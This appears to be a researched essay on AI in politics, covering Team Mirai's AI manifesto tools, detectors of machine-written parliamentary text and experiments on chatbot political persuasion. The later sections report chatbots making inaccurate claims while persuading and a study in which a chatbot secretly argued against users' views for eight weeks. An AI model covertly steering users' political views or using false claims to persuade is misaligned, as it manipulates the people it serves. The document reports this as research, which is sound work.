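Team Mirai was open about its use of AI. The party tells readers in *チームみらい 政策マニフェスト テーマ別解説版*, a guide to its manifesto by theme, that they can ask an AI questions and propose changes while chatting with it. The manifesto's GitHub repository became a public archive on 26 July 2025, so anyone can look up what people proposed. This archive matters because the published accounts come from people who like the project. Nishio writes about the party's work as "we", and Schneier and Sanders feature Anno in their book on AI and democracy.

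The resulting manifesto seems decent. A research institute at Waseda University in Tokyo rated it the best of any Japanese party's in 2025, on criteria such as clarity, consistency and specificity. The criteria also included civic participation, which helped Team Mirai.

### From 36,000 messages to thirteen findings

Team Mirai's other tool, AI Interview, collects opinions instead of edits. The party chooses a topic and posts a link on social media, and the software interviews whoever clicks on it. By 7 December 2025 it had conducted more than 8,200 interviews on about fifteen topics, totaling about 5,000 hours. The average is 37 minutes, but Schneier and Sanders say most conversations are short, so a few long ones, or windows left open, must account for much of the time.

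Nearly a third of the interview time went to a bill to reduce the number of members of parliament. One respondent spent 40 minutes on it in October. The interviewer asked whether parliament should shrink, then why that would bring it closer to the popular will, then whether cutting only the seats filled by proportional representation would make a difference. The respondent eventually resisted these questions about structure and insisted instead that parliament had to show the public it could reform itself, and that a smaller parliament would be an easy way to do that.

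An ordinary poll would have recorded this person as a "yes". In the interview, the person also gave a reason that the interviewer's questions hadn't been aimed at. But a model then summarised the consultation's more than 36,000 messages in thirteen key findings, with dozens of citations to individual conversations. That is an average of nearly 2,800 messages per finding, and a summary this short can easily leave out unusual arguments and positions that only a few people hold.

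The party publishes the interviews anonymously, so outsiders could test the summary. They could read 100 interviews chosen at random, write down each person's main argument and count how many appear in the thirteen findings. Summarizing the interviews again with a different model would show how much the findings depend on the choice of model.

Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the people who use his tools may not be typical voters and that the AI may give an incomplete or slanted account of what they say. So he uses the responses to learn about views he hadn't considered, and doesn't count them as votes. That is a reasonable way to use an unrepresentative sample, but it leaves him free to ignore responses he doesn't like.

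Team Mirai's manifesto for the lower house election of February 2026 is a good example. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, report that the party received more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions through its AI app. The biggest issue was the national sales tax, which the major parties wanted to cut. After looking at dozens of public suggestions, Team Mirai decided against a cut and proposed helping families through a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead. Sanders and Schneier don't report what most of the suggestions asked for, so it is unclear whether the party followed or overruled its contributors.

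Team Mirai won 11 seats in the lower house, where it previously had none. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) describes how the little-known party rose by promoting ideas such as government chatbots and self-driving buses. The party also had an unusual position on the main election issue and a popular app for organising volunteers, so its success can't be credited to the way it wrote its manifesto.

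Other campaigns summarise voters' views without asking them. In Indonesia in 2024, advisers to Ganjar Pranowo, another of Prabowo's opponents, had a dashboard that used OpenAI's technology to collect data online and predict talking points for him. Unlike Team Mirai's contributors, the people whose posts it collected didn't know they were helping a candidate decide what to talk about and couldn't check how the software had interpreted their posts.

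### Translation for voters and a leader with the wrong name

Translation seems the least controversial of the four uses, because the party has already decided what to say. It is also an obvious way to save money in countries where voters speak many languages. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a national campaign there has to reach voters who read different ones. Rizal told Reuters that he planned to take Pemilu.AI to India before its general election in spring 2024, but his plan isn't evidence that any candidate used the app there. Indonesia has hundreds of languages, and many people speak Javanese or Sundanese at home. Reuters describes how Pemilu.AI adapted its texts to each constituency, but not whether it could write in those languages.

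Machine translation also makes mistakes, as Plenter's test of DeepL showed, and mistakes in names may be the most awkward for a campaign. Nishio wrote his notes on Team Mirai in Japanese, and DeepL translated them into English. The surname of the party's leader, Takahiro Anno, is written 安野, which can also be read as Yasuno. DeepL used that reading, so he appears as "Takahiro Yasuno" in a list of the votes that the party's candidates received.

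This does no harm in notes with a warning about machine translation, but it could lose votes on a leaflet, because voters will look for the name on a ballot paper. A party with no staff who read the language is unlikely to catch the mistake, and such parties have the most reason to use machine translation. Having one native speaker read each leaflet would catch most such errors and be much cheaper than a full translation.

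A campaign could quite easily document its translations by publishing the original next to each version, naming the tool and saying who checked the result. Voters who read both languages could then see whether the party was making the same promises to everyone.

### The prime minister's aide on the train

Editing is probably the most common of the four uses, since it takes seconds and anyone with a phone can do it, but it rarely becomes public. One British case did because a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, on Friday 13 November 2026. The aide was using ChatGPT to work on a speech, and Burnham was due to address the Welsh Labour conference in Cardiff. The *Mail on Sunday* published the pictures that weekend. The aide had asked for ways to make the speech "a little more emotive", according to *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd,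 2026).

Downing Street didn't deny that an aide had used ChatGPT on one of Burnham's speeches. AFP's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Burnham "writes most of his own speeches" and that the aide had sought feedback on a draft "that had already been written". The Press Association, a news agency, reported that ChatGPT's suggestions were not used in the final speech.

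If this is accurate, the model had no effect on what the audience heard, but outsiders can't confirm it without the earlier draft and ChatGPT's reply. The spokesperson also didn't say who had written this draft, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). "Most of his own speeches" means he may not write all of them, and prime ministers have long had speechwriters.

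The case is still unusually well documented for a private edit, because the request was photographed. It also shows that an editor can be asked for more than corrections. Making a speech more emotive would change the audience's impression of the speaker in a way that correcting its grammar wouldn't, because listeners take the emotion to be the speaker's own. A human speechwriter does the same job but usually knows the politician and can tell which feelings are plausible.

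An earlier report about Burnham is much harder to assess. In September 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that AI had written his letter thanking the people of Manchester, where he had been mayor. BriefTea's sixty-word summary of the report, *Burnham's Manchester letter reportedly written using AI*, cites "data" suggesting that Burnham didn't write the letter himself, but doesn't explain what the data were.

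The claim that an aide wrote the letter is separate from the claim that AI was used. An aide could have written it without AI, or Burnham could have written it and had a chatbot tidy it up. If the data came from an AI-text detector, they might support the claim about AI, but they couldn't show who wrote the letter. Such detectors are also better at estimating how common AI is across thousands of parliamentary speeches than at judging one short letter. The letter should therefore count as an unconfirmed report, whereas Downing Street has confirmed that the aide used ChatGPT.

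## How much official political text is now written with AI?

Politicians rarely say when a chatbot wrote their text, so researchers estimate how common this is by running detectors over public records. In early 2026, a detector flagged at least one paragraph as machine-written in about 15% of the British government's written statements to parliament. The Economist estimated in September 2026 that about one word in ten in House of Commons speeches was machine-written. Both figures need some correction and interpretation, and neither covers manifestos.

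### How a detector works

The simplest way to look for machine-written text is to count phrases associated with AI. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that ChatGPT likes to open parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak in support of". PoliticsHome found "I rise to speak" 601 times in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2024 figure is low partly because parliament closed for several weeks for an election. Politicians also used the phrase long before ChatGPT, so saying it is not evidence that a particular politician used AI.

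Detectors use much more of the text, and there are three main kinds. The first looks for a watermark, which the company running the model has to add. For example, the program that picks each token might secretly favour half of the vocabulary. An ordinary text of 200 tokens would have about 100 from that half, give or take 7, so a text with 150 would almost certainly be watermarked. The second kind measures how predictable a text is to a language model, since models tend to choose probable words. The third is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine text, as in the discriminator test.

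Pangram, a commercial detector used in most of the recent political studies, is a trained classifier that splits a document into sections, classifies each one and reports the share that looks machine-written. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, chose it because independent evaluations had rated it the strongest commercial detector, though Pangram partly funded their work. A company spokesperson puts its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, at 0.01%, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026).

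### Detectors for two parliaments

For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Minerva Suvanto, Andrea McGlinchey, Peter Barclay and Mattias Wahde built their own detectors, one for English and one for Swedish. They wanted anyone to be able to inspect the reasons for each classification, because a false accusation can damage a politician's reputation.

The Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals from members of parliament. The British texts are written statements from Hansard, the official record, though they are often mislabelled as motions, including in the universities' press releases. Ministers use written statements to report decisions and events to parliament, so the British results cover ministers and the officials who draft for them, and can't be applied to ordinary MPs.

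To train a detector, the researchers paired human texts with machine texts on the same subjects. They took 1,400 texts per country from 2014 to 2020 (up to mid-2021 in Sweden), before chatbots were in common use. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, summarised each text. A model then wrote a new text from the summary in a separate session, so it couldn't see the original. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half the British ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the other half. This imitates a politician asking a chatbot to turn a few key points into a full draft.

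The researchers split the texts into paragraphs, dropped those under 30 words and removed all punctuation. The classifier then gives each paragraph a score:

s = α + Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often a word or pair of neighbouring words occurs, wᵢ is its weight and α is a constant. A score of zero or more means "machine-written". Each weight starts from a simple count:

wᵢ = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ is the number of times the word occurs in the machine texts and c₀ the number in the human ones. If "constructive" occurred 30 times in machine texts and 10 times in human ones, it would start at (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. Training then raises or lowers the weights to reduce the number of mistakes. Because the score is only a sum, a program can colour each word by its contribution.

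One machine-written paragraph, which includes a promise to [SYNTH] "work with our partners to uphold our values and interests", scores 13.6 on the detector. Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK", which human writers of these statements prefer, lowers the score to 8.8. After seven such replacements it is still 2.9, so the detector doesn't depend on just one or two words. Asking Gemini to make the paragraph sound more human lowered the score to −0.3, just low enough to pass as human, but also made the text much shorter.

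The detectors wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human-written English paragraphs held back from training, and 4.3% of the Swedish ones. Those error rates are far too high for a long document, because each of its paragraphs could be wrongly flagged. For the real texts, the researchers therefore ignored paragraphs with scores close to zero and counted a paragraph as machine-written only if it scored at least 5 in English or 7 in Swedish. Scores that far from zero had been right at least 98% of the time. This stricter rule also makes the detector easier to evade, since the paragraph with seven replaced words would no longer count as machine-written.

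### What the detectors found

Suvanto and colleagues ran the detectors on 4,209 British statements from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish motions from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They first classified each text as a whole, then paragraph by paragraph. The table shows the share of texts flagged by each method.

| UK year | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Swedish session | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
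|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Sweden and Britain differ in how much of a text seems to come from a model. In the latest Swedish session, the number of motions flagged as a whole is about two-thirds of the number with at least one flagged paragraph. In Britain, the ratio is about one-seventh. Swedish members may be getting chatbots to write entire motions, while British departments may be pasting a few generated paragraphs into statements that several officials have worked on. But part of the gap must come from the detectors, because the British one raises more false alarms on paragraphs.

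Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that around 300 of about 3,000 Swedish motions in the latest session were written with AI help. It describes the 3,000 as all the motions submitted, but the researchers had removed every motion under 2,000 characters, more than half of the total. Members may use AI less for short motions because they are easier to write by hand, or more because they are routine.

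None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched them for words such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and checked the matches by hand. A member could have disclosed it elsewhere, such as on a website, but readers could not have known that from the official record.

Both universities also report that political parties did not differ significantly. In a Swedish summary, *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI*, Delaryd (2026) writes more loosely of "no major differences". The study contains no figures by party, so outsiders can't check either version. For Britain the comparison would mean little anyway, because ministers belong to the governing party, which was the Conservatives until July 2024 and Labour afterwards. Comparing the parties would mostly compare earlier years with later ones.

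### Correcting for false alarms

A detector flags some human texts and misses some machine ones, so the share it flags is not the true share. Let t be the true share of texts with AI content, d the detection rate (the share of these texts that the detector catches) and f the false positive rate. The share flagged is then

observed = t × d + (1 − t) × f

and solving for t gives

t = (observed − f) / (d − f)

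OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all the British statements from that year were written without it. The 3.5% flagged in 2022 is therefore probably mostly false alarms. Suppose f is 3.5% and the detector catches 95% of texts with AI content. The 2026 figure, rounded to 15%, then becomes

(0.15 − 0.035) / (0.95 − 0.035) = 0.126

or about 12.6%. The 2021 rate of 2.35% is a better estimate of f, since it includes no month with ChatGPT, and it gives 13.7%. The two rates differ by less than it seems. One text was 0.13% of the 2021 total, which means there were about 770 statements that year, and the detector flagged about 18 of them, compared with about 27 in 2022. That could easily be chance.

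These false alarms arise mainly because a statement is counted if any one of its paragraphs is flagged. If each paragraph had a 0.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a 12-paragraph statement would have a 2.4% chance (1 − 0.998¹²) of containing at least one false flag. When the detectors classified whole texts, they wrongly flagged only one from Britain in 2021 and one from Sweden's 2021–22 session. The whole-text figures therefore need almost no correction for false alarms, but they leave out statements in which only a paragraph or two came from a model.

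The detection rate is harder to estimate. The published test results imply that the English detector caught about 97% of machine-written paragraphs, but those paragraphs were written entirely by the two models whose text it was trained on. It probably catches a smaller share of paragraphs that another model wrote or an official revised. The next table shows how much this matters.

| False positive rate | Detection rate | Estimated true share in 2026 |
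|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 95% | 12.6% |
| 2.35% | 95% | 13.7% |
| 2.35% | 70% | 18.7% |
| 2.35% | 50% | 26.5% |

Missed texts could therefore change the estimate much more than false alarms do, and they could also distort the trend. The researchers trained the detector on machine-written examples from the models that were current when they built it, so it may be worse at recognising text from the models people used in 2023. Some of the rise would then come from better detection of recent text. But it is hard to explain the whole rise this way, especially in Sweden, where whole-text detections went from almost none to 6.5%.

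False alarms matter most when judging individual texts. With a false-alarm rate (f) of 2.35% and a detection rate (d) of 95%, about one in seven of the British statements flagged in 2026 would be a false alarm. In 2023, when few statements had any AI content, about half of those flagged would be. Edinburgh Napier University (2026) reports 243 flagged British ministers' statements in total. At the 2021 rate, the detector would have flagged about 99 of the 4,209 statements even if nobody had used AI, so a list of the 243 would include many that people wrote unaided.

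### One word in ten

The Economist instead ran spoken contributions from Hansard (speeches, questions and comments of more than 100 words) through Pangram, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Pangram flagged up to 20% of what members said in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025, the second-highest rate among the legislatures compared. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, reports about one-tenth for the British House of Commons and a higher figure for the House of Lords. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, describes the British figure as one word in ten.

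This figure looks lower than the 15% of written statements, but the two studies count different things. In the study by Suvanto and colleagues, the average British statement has about 530 words and the average paragraph has 45. If each flagged statement contained just one machine-written paragraph, models would have written only 1.3% of all the words in the statements. If models had written the flagged statements in full, the share would be about 15%. The low whole-text rate suggests that the true share is much closer to 1.3%, so the share of machine-written text is probably considerably higher in MPs' speeches than in ministers' statements.

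A small check of speeches in the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, supports The Economist's general finding. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, used Pangram on 300 speech extracts from before ChatGPT and 300 later ones of similar length and type. Pangram flagged none of the early extracts and 43 of the later ones. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the May 2026 election. Allen warns that the extracts don't represent all Senedd debate. The extracts were all in English, because Pangram doesn't cover Welsh.

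Pangram's lack of false alarms on 300 human texts is encouraging, but the sample is too small to confirm its advertised false positive rate of 0.01%. A detector with a 1% rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 300 human texts. Even at 1%, false alarms would account for only about three of Allen's 43 flagged texts.

Other official text shows a similar rise. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimated that the AI share of United Nations press releases grew from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% by autumn 2024. Atkinson and O'Bryan ran the AI detector Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. It flagged almost nothing in 2021, but by early 2026 the average share flagged was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, with wide margins of error. The highest share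 for any source was 13%, for China's internet regulator. Independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese is limited.

### What a detector can't settle

Detectors generally miss light use. Luc Berthold, a Canadian Conservative MP, told The Canadian Press that he uses AI for research and will probably use a sentence from it "if the sentence is really good". One borrowed sentence is too short for Pangram, which needs about 70 tokens, and the English and Swedish detectors ignored paragraphs under 30 words. Detectors also can't pick up research help if the politician writes the speech. But a chatbot that polishes a human draft may change enough words to get it flagged, even though every argument came from a person. The percentage of flagged text doesn't distinguish between these uses.

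Some writers are also more likely to be wrongly accused of using AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite research showing that detectors were biased against people writing English as a second language. A low average false positive rate can hide this bias when only a few of the writers are non-native speakers. For members who were in parliament before 2022, the detector can be tested on their old speeches. If it flags those too, its flags on their recent speeches shouldn't count as evidence of AI use.

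A flagged speech also doesn't show who used the chatbot. Smith points out that Canadian MPs depend on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that backbenchers can get speeches on some bills from civil servants. If one aide generates a paragraph and 20 members read it out, a detector finds 20 cases, though only one person used AI and the members may not know. According to Allen, many Welsh members were already reading out whatever a busy researcher had printed for them, so for them the change is in how the researcher works.

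Politicians' denials are also weak evidence. Allen mentions an MP who denied using AI after The Economist's analysis flagged his speeches, but said that he and his assistant joked about how often his style resembled a chatbot's. Allen finds this unconvincing, but the denial could be true, since people pick up phrases from what they read and MPs now read a lot of machine-written text. Only drafts or chatbot logs could show whether he used AI, and MPs' offices have little reason to publish them.

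### Nobody has checked the manifestos

No published study appears to have run an AI-text detector on party manifestos. The figures for motions and speeches are a poor substitute. A member may write a motion in an afternoon and few people will read it, while a manifesto goes through months of drafting, comment and approval, which gives more people a chance to use a chatbot but also to rewrite what it produced.

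The closest study is *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), which examines the websites, emails and X posts of American candidates for offices from mayor to the US Congress. The website text comes from home, biography and policy pages, and the policy pages are much like short personal manifestos. The full dataset covers 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers found a website or account for about two-thirds of them. Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and campaigns that used it often didn't disclose it.

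Incumbents' campaigns produced significantly less text written with AI than challengers' campaigns. This may be because challengers usually have fewer staff and no old policy pages to reuse. If parties behave similarly, new and small ones will be the first to publish machine-written manifestos. Models also seem to imitate these parties worst.

A study of manifestos would be fairly easy. The Manifesto Project's archive has thousands from before 2022, in dozens of languages, so researchers could measure a detector's false positive rate for each language and even each party, then run the same detector on manifestos published since. A typical manifesto is long enough to give a useful estimate of the share of text flagged, and using that share instead of checking whether any paragraph was flagged would avoid most of the problem with false alarms. The hardest part would be the smaller languages,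 for which few detectors exist. Suvanto and colleagues found no public detector even for Swedish and had to build their own.

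## Does machine-written political text change minds or votes?

Machine-written political text changes what people say they think, at least for a while. In experiments, one message of about 200 words typically moves readers by 5 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with a chatbot often moves them further. There is much less evidence about votes, and none of the experiments below recorded how anyone voted. The experiment closest to everyday use found that eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot changed support for a policy by only about one percentage point.

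In most of the experiments, researchers pay people to take an online survey and randomly choose who gets the persuasive text. The others, the control group, get nothing or something unrelated to politics. If readers then rate a policy at 56 out of 100 on average and the control group rates it at 50, the text had an effect of 6 points. This is an average, so it doesn't show how many readers changed sides. They could all have moved by 6 points, or a tenth of them by 60, and a reader who goes from 20 to 26 still opposes the policy.

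### A single message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 25,982 US adults each gave their views on one of ten policy issues. Some first read a 150- to 250-word message by one of 24 language models, some read one by a human, and the control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinions 5.77 points towards the position it argued for. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers, though these were researchers, not professional campaigners.

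Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. Ten times as many parameters added about 2.9 points in the main analysis. A curve that fitted the data better levels off sooner, and predicts a gain of less than one point from a model ten times larger than the biggest one tested. Qwen1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus, one of the best commercial models at the time. A likely reason is that a short message mainly has to be clear, stay on topic and argue for the assigned side, and the best models of 2024 already did this. Newer models may find better arguments, but they can't improve much on those basics.

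Machine-written text can also change minds on issues people have already thought about. In three experiments with a total of 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*) found that the messages shifted opinions even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons and a carbon tax.

It is less clear how long the effect of one message lasts. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video clip from partisan media can still have an effect up to a week later. That material wasn't machine-written, but there is no obvious reason why the effect of a chatbot's leaflet would last longer. If it doesn't, a leaflet that arrives a month before polling day may have little effect by then.

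### Does it matter if readers know?

Legislators have proposed labels for machine-written text, partly to make readers more critical of it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written message, with any factual errors corrected, about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

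The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate readers thought the message was, or whether they would share it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This is consistent with the label weakening the messages by up to about 18%, but not with it halving their effect. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

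Labelling a model as biased might reduce its persuasiveness more than labelling it an "expert AI model". In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected the misconception 28% less when people first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party, though most of the effect remained. A party that wants to make a rival's chatbot less persuasive would probably do better to call it biased than to point out that it is a machine.

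### Tailoring the message to the reader

Before chatbots, campaigns already practised microtargeting, using personal data to send different voters different advertisements. A language model makes this much cheaper because it can write a new message for each reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive. American participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves. For some, GPT-4 used up to nine of their demographic and political characteristics to write a message of about 200 words on the spot. Others got GPT-4's best general message, or one tailored to characteristics they didn't have.

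The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a control group that read no message.

| Issue | Untailored | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did no better than the general message, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. Giving GPT-4 more of the reader's characteristics didn't help either. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may have stereotyped its readers. Messages tailored to the wrong person had only half the effect of the general message (last column), so campaigns with poor data risk doing worse by tailoring.

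This result came from one 2023 model, and later work found a small benefit from tailoring. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations in the UK, three ways of personalising the arguments added an average of 0.43 points, and none added more than one point. Tailoring may still help a campaign choose which issue to raise with each voter. These experiments didn't test that, because they assigned the issue and varied only how the model argued.

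### Conversations with a chatbot

The UK study is the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some people a 200-word message instead. Conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, which implies an effect of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

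*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one on controversial American issues. The UK result is probably the better guide because its sample was large enough to measure a three-point difference precisely, but the advantage may well depend on the issue.

Most of the extra persuasion seems to come from facts, or at least from statements that sound like facts. The researchers gave the models eight instructions. "Be as persuasive as you can" produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners use, arguing from the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing", did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3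 points. A chatbot can make many more claims than a leaflet, and can choose them to answer the person's objections.

When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven would be inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

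Smaller organizations can also build persuasive chatbots. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the standard GPT-4o of August 2024.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements and human experts

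A party that already runs advertisements needs to know whether a chatbot would work better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with advertisements in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models from 2025 across two experiments with 19,145 Americans. They measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards, so the results are in percentage points.

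In the first experiment, conversations with the four models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9, but the advertisement's figure is an estimate adapted from an earlier study because a technical fault left the video blank. That study found no significant difference between an older model and human persuasion, so newer models seem to have improved.

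The comparison favors the chatbots in one respect, because they typically wrote more than 600 words to each person, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. Telling the chatbots to use facts also worked less reliably than in Britain. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive in these experiments but made OpenAI's GPT models considerably less persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the best models were also more persuasive in written conversations than human experts who had prepared and had an incentive to win. People may do better face to face, where their standing and their rapport with the listener count for more. This matters for campaigns because volunteers usually talk to voters on the doorstep, not by text.

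### Candidates in three elections

Opinions about a policy are easier to change than opinions about a well-known candidate. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change opinions of candidates in three national elections. The chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The table gives the average shift towards the chatbot's candidate among people who had favoured the other one.

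| Country | Participants | Timing | Shift | Loss of effect without facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | about two months before the 2024 vote | 3.9 points to Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 to Trump | – |
| Canada | 1,530 | the week before the April 2025 vote | about 10 points | more than half |
| Poland | 2,118 | the two weeks before the May 2025 vote | about 10 points | 78% |

The table has two figures for Trump because the published accounts differ. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University report, gives 1.51 points, while *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* (Czarnek, Science in Poland) gives 2.3. David Rand, a senior author on the research, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. About a third of that shift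 remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the research.

The effect may have been smaller in the United States because nearly everyone there already had a firm opinion of Trump. Vargiu and Nai report a related result that fits this explanation, with shifts of more than 10 points in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. If familiarity is the reason, chatbots will have the most influence in local elections, referendums and contests between little-known candidates.

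The researchers measured these shifts on a 0–100 scale of preference and also asked people how they meant to vote. Rand said that about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Intentions reported minutes after a conversation may not last until polling day.

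In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the opponent, despite instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai worry that persuasion by AI can exploit gaps in the models' information.

Poland is also the only country in these experiments where English isn't a main language. The effect there was as large as in Canada, which suggests the results may generalize, but a result from one country isn't enough to tell how persuasive models are in Latvian or Greek. Models write less convincingly for some parties and languages than for others, so the persuasion effect for those may be smaller than the one measured in English.

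### Getting people to act

An election also depends on which supporters turn out. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured actions as well as opinions. A chatbot spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and clicked the button. The share of people who signed was higher than in a control group that had chatted about something non-political, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

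The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign. In the first experiment, the two effects had almost no correlation (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and instruction. In the second, the instruction to use facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques added 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did.

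So a chatbot that barely changes anyone's mind could still help a party by getting its existing supporters to vote. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes a minute, while voting may mean a trip to a polling station weeks later.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to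 everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in a normal survey experiment. This allows a comparison of the two kinds of persuasion on the same issue with the same kind of participants.

The secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. Eight weeks of secret persuasion would have changed the result by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation by 21 points.

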